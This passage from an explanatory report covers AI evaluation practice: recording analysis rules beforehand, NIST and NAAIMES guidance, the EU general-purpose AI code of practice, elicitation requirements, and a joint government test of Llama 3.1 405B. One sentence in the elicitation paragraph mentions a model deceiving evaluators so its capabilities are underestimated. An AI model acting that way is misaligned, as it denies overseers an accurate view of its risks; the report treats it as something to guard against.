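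Evaluators can guard against choosing settings after seeing the results by recording them beforehand. Li, Fan and Zhuang stored their rules in a version-controlled file, and their analysis program computes the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. They avoid the word "pre-registration" because no outside registry holds the plan.

Plans sometimes have to change, and a log of the changes lets readers judge whether the reasons were sound. Chen reports two changes. Following a stopping rule set in advance, Chen dropped one agent from a later experiment because the breakdown under study hadn't occurred in any of the agent's 120 pilot runs. Chen had also planned to review a sample of 200 breakdowns, but only 106 existed, so the review covered all of them.

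### Official guidance and joint tests

NIST's AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. The initial draft, from January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 still links to that draft. The NAAIMES guidance takes three principles for designing an evaluation from NIST: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. These often conflict. For example, a prompt that suits one company's product may produce results that can't be compared with anyone else's.

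The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places additional requirements on developers whose models pose systemic risks. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. According to NAAIMES, an appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal validity (the result is sound within the test) and external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside it).

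The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the chapter's requirements on elicitation, which favour tuning. Developers must minimise the risk of underestimating a model, including through deception by the model. Their methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way it is expected to be used. Examples include adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. If a well-funded criminal group could let an agent work for a week, a one-hour limit would not match that group's abilities.

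Developers don't have to sign the code. They can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the European Commission due to start enforcing them a year later.

Governments have also tested models together. For the November 2024 launch of NAAIMES, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up answers to questions about supplied texts. They reported that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results. Later joint tests covered agents and more languages.

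The network's 2026 guidance doesn't specify how much of this work is enough for an evaluator with little money, which steps such an evaluator should prioritize, or whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.
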